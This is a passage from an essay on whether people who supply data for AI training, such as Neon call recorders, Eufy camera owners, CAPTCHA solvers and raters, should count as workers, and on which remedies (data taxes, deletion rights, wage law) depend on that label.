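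The word "dividend" suggests a share rather than a wage. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, whether or not they work in the oil industry. A data dividend could work the same way, with people receiving a share because they live in the state, regardless of how much they use the internet.

Some companies have since paid people directly. In September 2025 the phone app Neon offered 30 cents a minute for recordings of calls between its users, and up to $30 a day for calls to other people. It sold the recordings to AI companies, and its terms gave it a very broad, irrevocable licence to do so. The app became popular, then went offline within days because a security flaw had exposed users' recordings. At 30 cents a minute, a user would earn $18 for an hour of calls, more than the median data worker in the American survey earned per hour.

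Suppose a woman rings her mother every Sunday and now lets Neon record the call. She would have made the call anyway, so she has sold permission to record her rather than an hour's labour. Under the draft chapter of the national accounts, her payment would count as rent. If she talks to another Neon user for an hour only for the money, she is doing a job. Neon would pay the same for both calls, so the payment doesn't turn the Sunday call into work, but it does give her a reason to make other calls as work.

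In early 2025 Eufy, which makes home security cameras, was paying owners $2 for each video of someone stealing a parcel or trying a car door, to train AI. It also encouraged them to stage the thefts. An owner who sends in footage of a real thief has done little more than pass on a recording, but one who stages the theft of her own parcel has plainly done some work for Eufy, even if she enjoyed it.

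If a search engine paid for each query, some people would search all day for the money, which would make their clicks much less informative. The company would then have to check the searches or tell people what to search for, which would make the arrangement much more like a workplace.

Payment also does nothing for people who never agreed to the deal, which was Viljoen's objection. Neon said it recorded only its user's side of a call unless both people had the app, but one side of a conversation can reveal a lot about the other person.

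### Whether the category becomes too wide

The sociologist Alessandro Gandini argued in 2021 that the term "digital labour" had come to cover too much to explain anything. Critics had used it to draw attention to unpaid activity on social media, but it spread to couriers, freelancers and almost anyone else whose work involves a platform. Their problems differ, so such a broad term isn't much help with any of them.

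If everyone who uses a search engine counted as an AI worker, the typical AI worker would earn nothing and work for a few minutes a day without knowing it. We would then learn almost nothing about image labellers in Kenya from a survey of AI workers' pay, because they would be so few among the billions of users.

Data workers also ask for higher wages, mental health care after hours of looking at violent material, and an end to secrecy agreements that stop them from talking about their jobs. These changes would mean little to most users. Someone using a search engine, for example, has no wage to raise and is free to talk about her searches. A volunteer moderator is an exception, since she may see the same violent posts as a paid one and need the same care. But she needs it because of the moderating, whether or not a company trains anything on her decisions.

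Those who want users and paid workers to act together reply that companies can replace paid workers with unpaid users. The early reCAPTCHA and Cursor's code suggestions both did this to some extent. If raters went on strike for better pay, a company might rely more on its users' thumbs-up clicks for a while, and those users would help break the strike without knowing about it. If only people with contracts counted as workers, these jobs would also seem to have disappeared, although people are still doing some of them.

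The best practical argument for counting users as workers, at least when they solve CAPTCHAs or rate answers, is that their unpaid work can threaten paid workers' jobs. But we can recognise that threat without calling users workers. When a supermarket installs self-service tills, the cashiers' union can bargain over how many there will be without enrolling the shoppers. The shoppers may not side with the cashiers if the new tills shorten queues. Similarly, users of a free chatbot could sympathise with its raters but still not want to pay for it.

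### Remedies that need the label and remedies that don't

Many of the things people want for users don't depend on whether users are workers.

| Remedy | Do users have to count as workers? |
|---|---|
| A right to refuse training or delete data | No; privacy law can give it to anyone whose data a company holds |
| Group claims for damages | No; the Dutch Facebook users claimed under privacy law |
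| A tax on companies' use of data | No; a state can tax companies and spend the money on everyone |
| Public control over what companies collect | No; citizens can have a say whether or not they supply data |
| Joint bargaining over data | Not if lawmakers or regulators specifically allow it |
| A minimum wage or back pay | Yes; wage law covers only people who work for somebody |
| Protection from dismissal for going on strike | Yes, but most users have no job to lose |

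A tax would avoid having to work out what each person's data is worth. The Data Workers Union, a Dutch art project that Duncan describes, proposes taxing data production to fund a basic income. People who never go online would get the income too, so it wouldn't be pay for supplying data.

The right to delete data could help a data strike more than labour law would. Labour law protects strikers' jobs, but users who withhold data mainly need to keep the service and to know that the company has stopped using the data it already has. Deleting that data isn't enough if the company keeps a model trained on it. Vincent, Li and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

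The remedies that require users to count as workers would bring most users very little. At $7.25 an hour, solving a 13-second CAPTCHA would earn a user less than three cents, and sending the payment might cost more than that. At the same rate, a company would owe more than $200 a week to a volunteer who moderates its forum for 30 hours a week, so she has good reason to care whether she legally counts as a worker.
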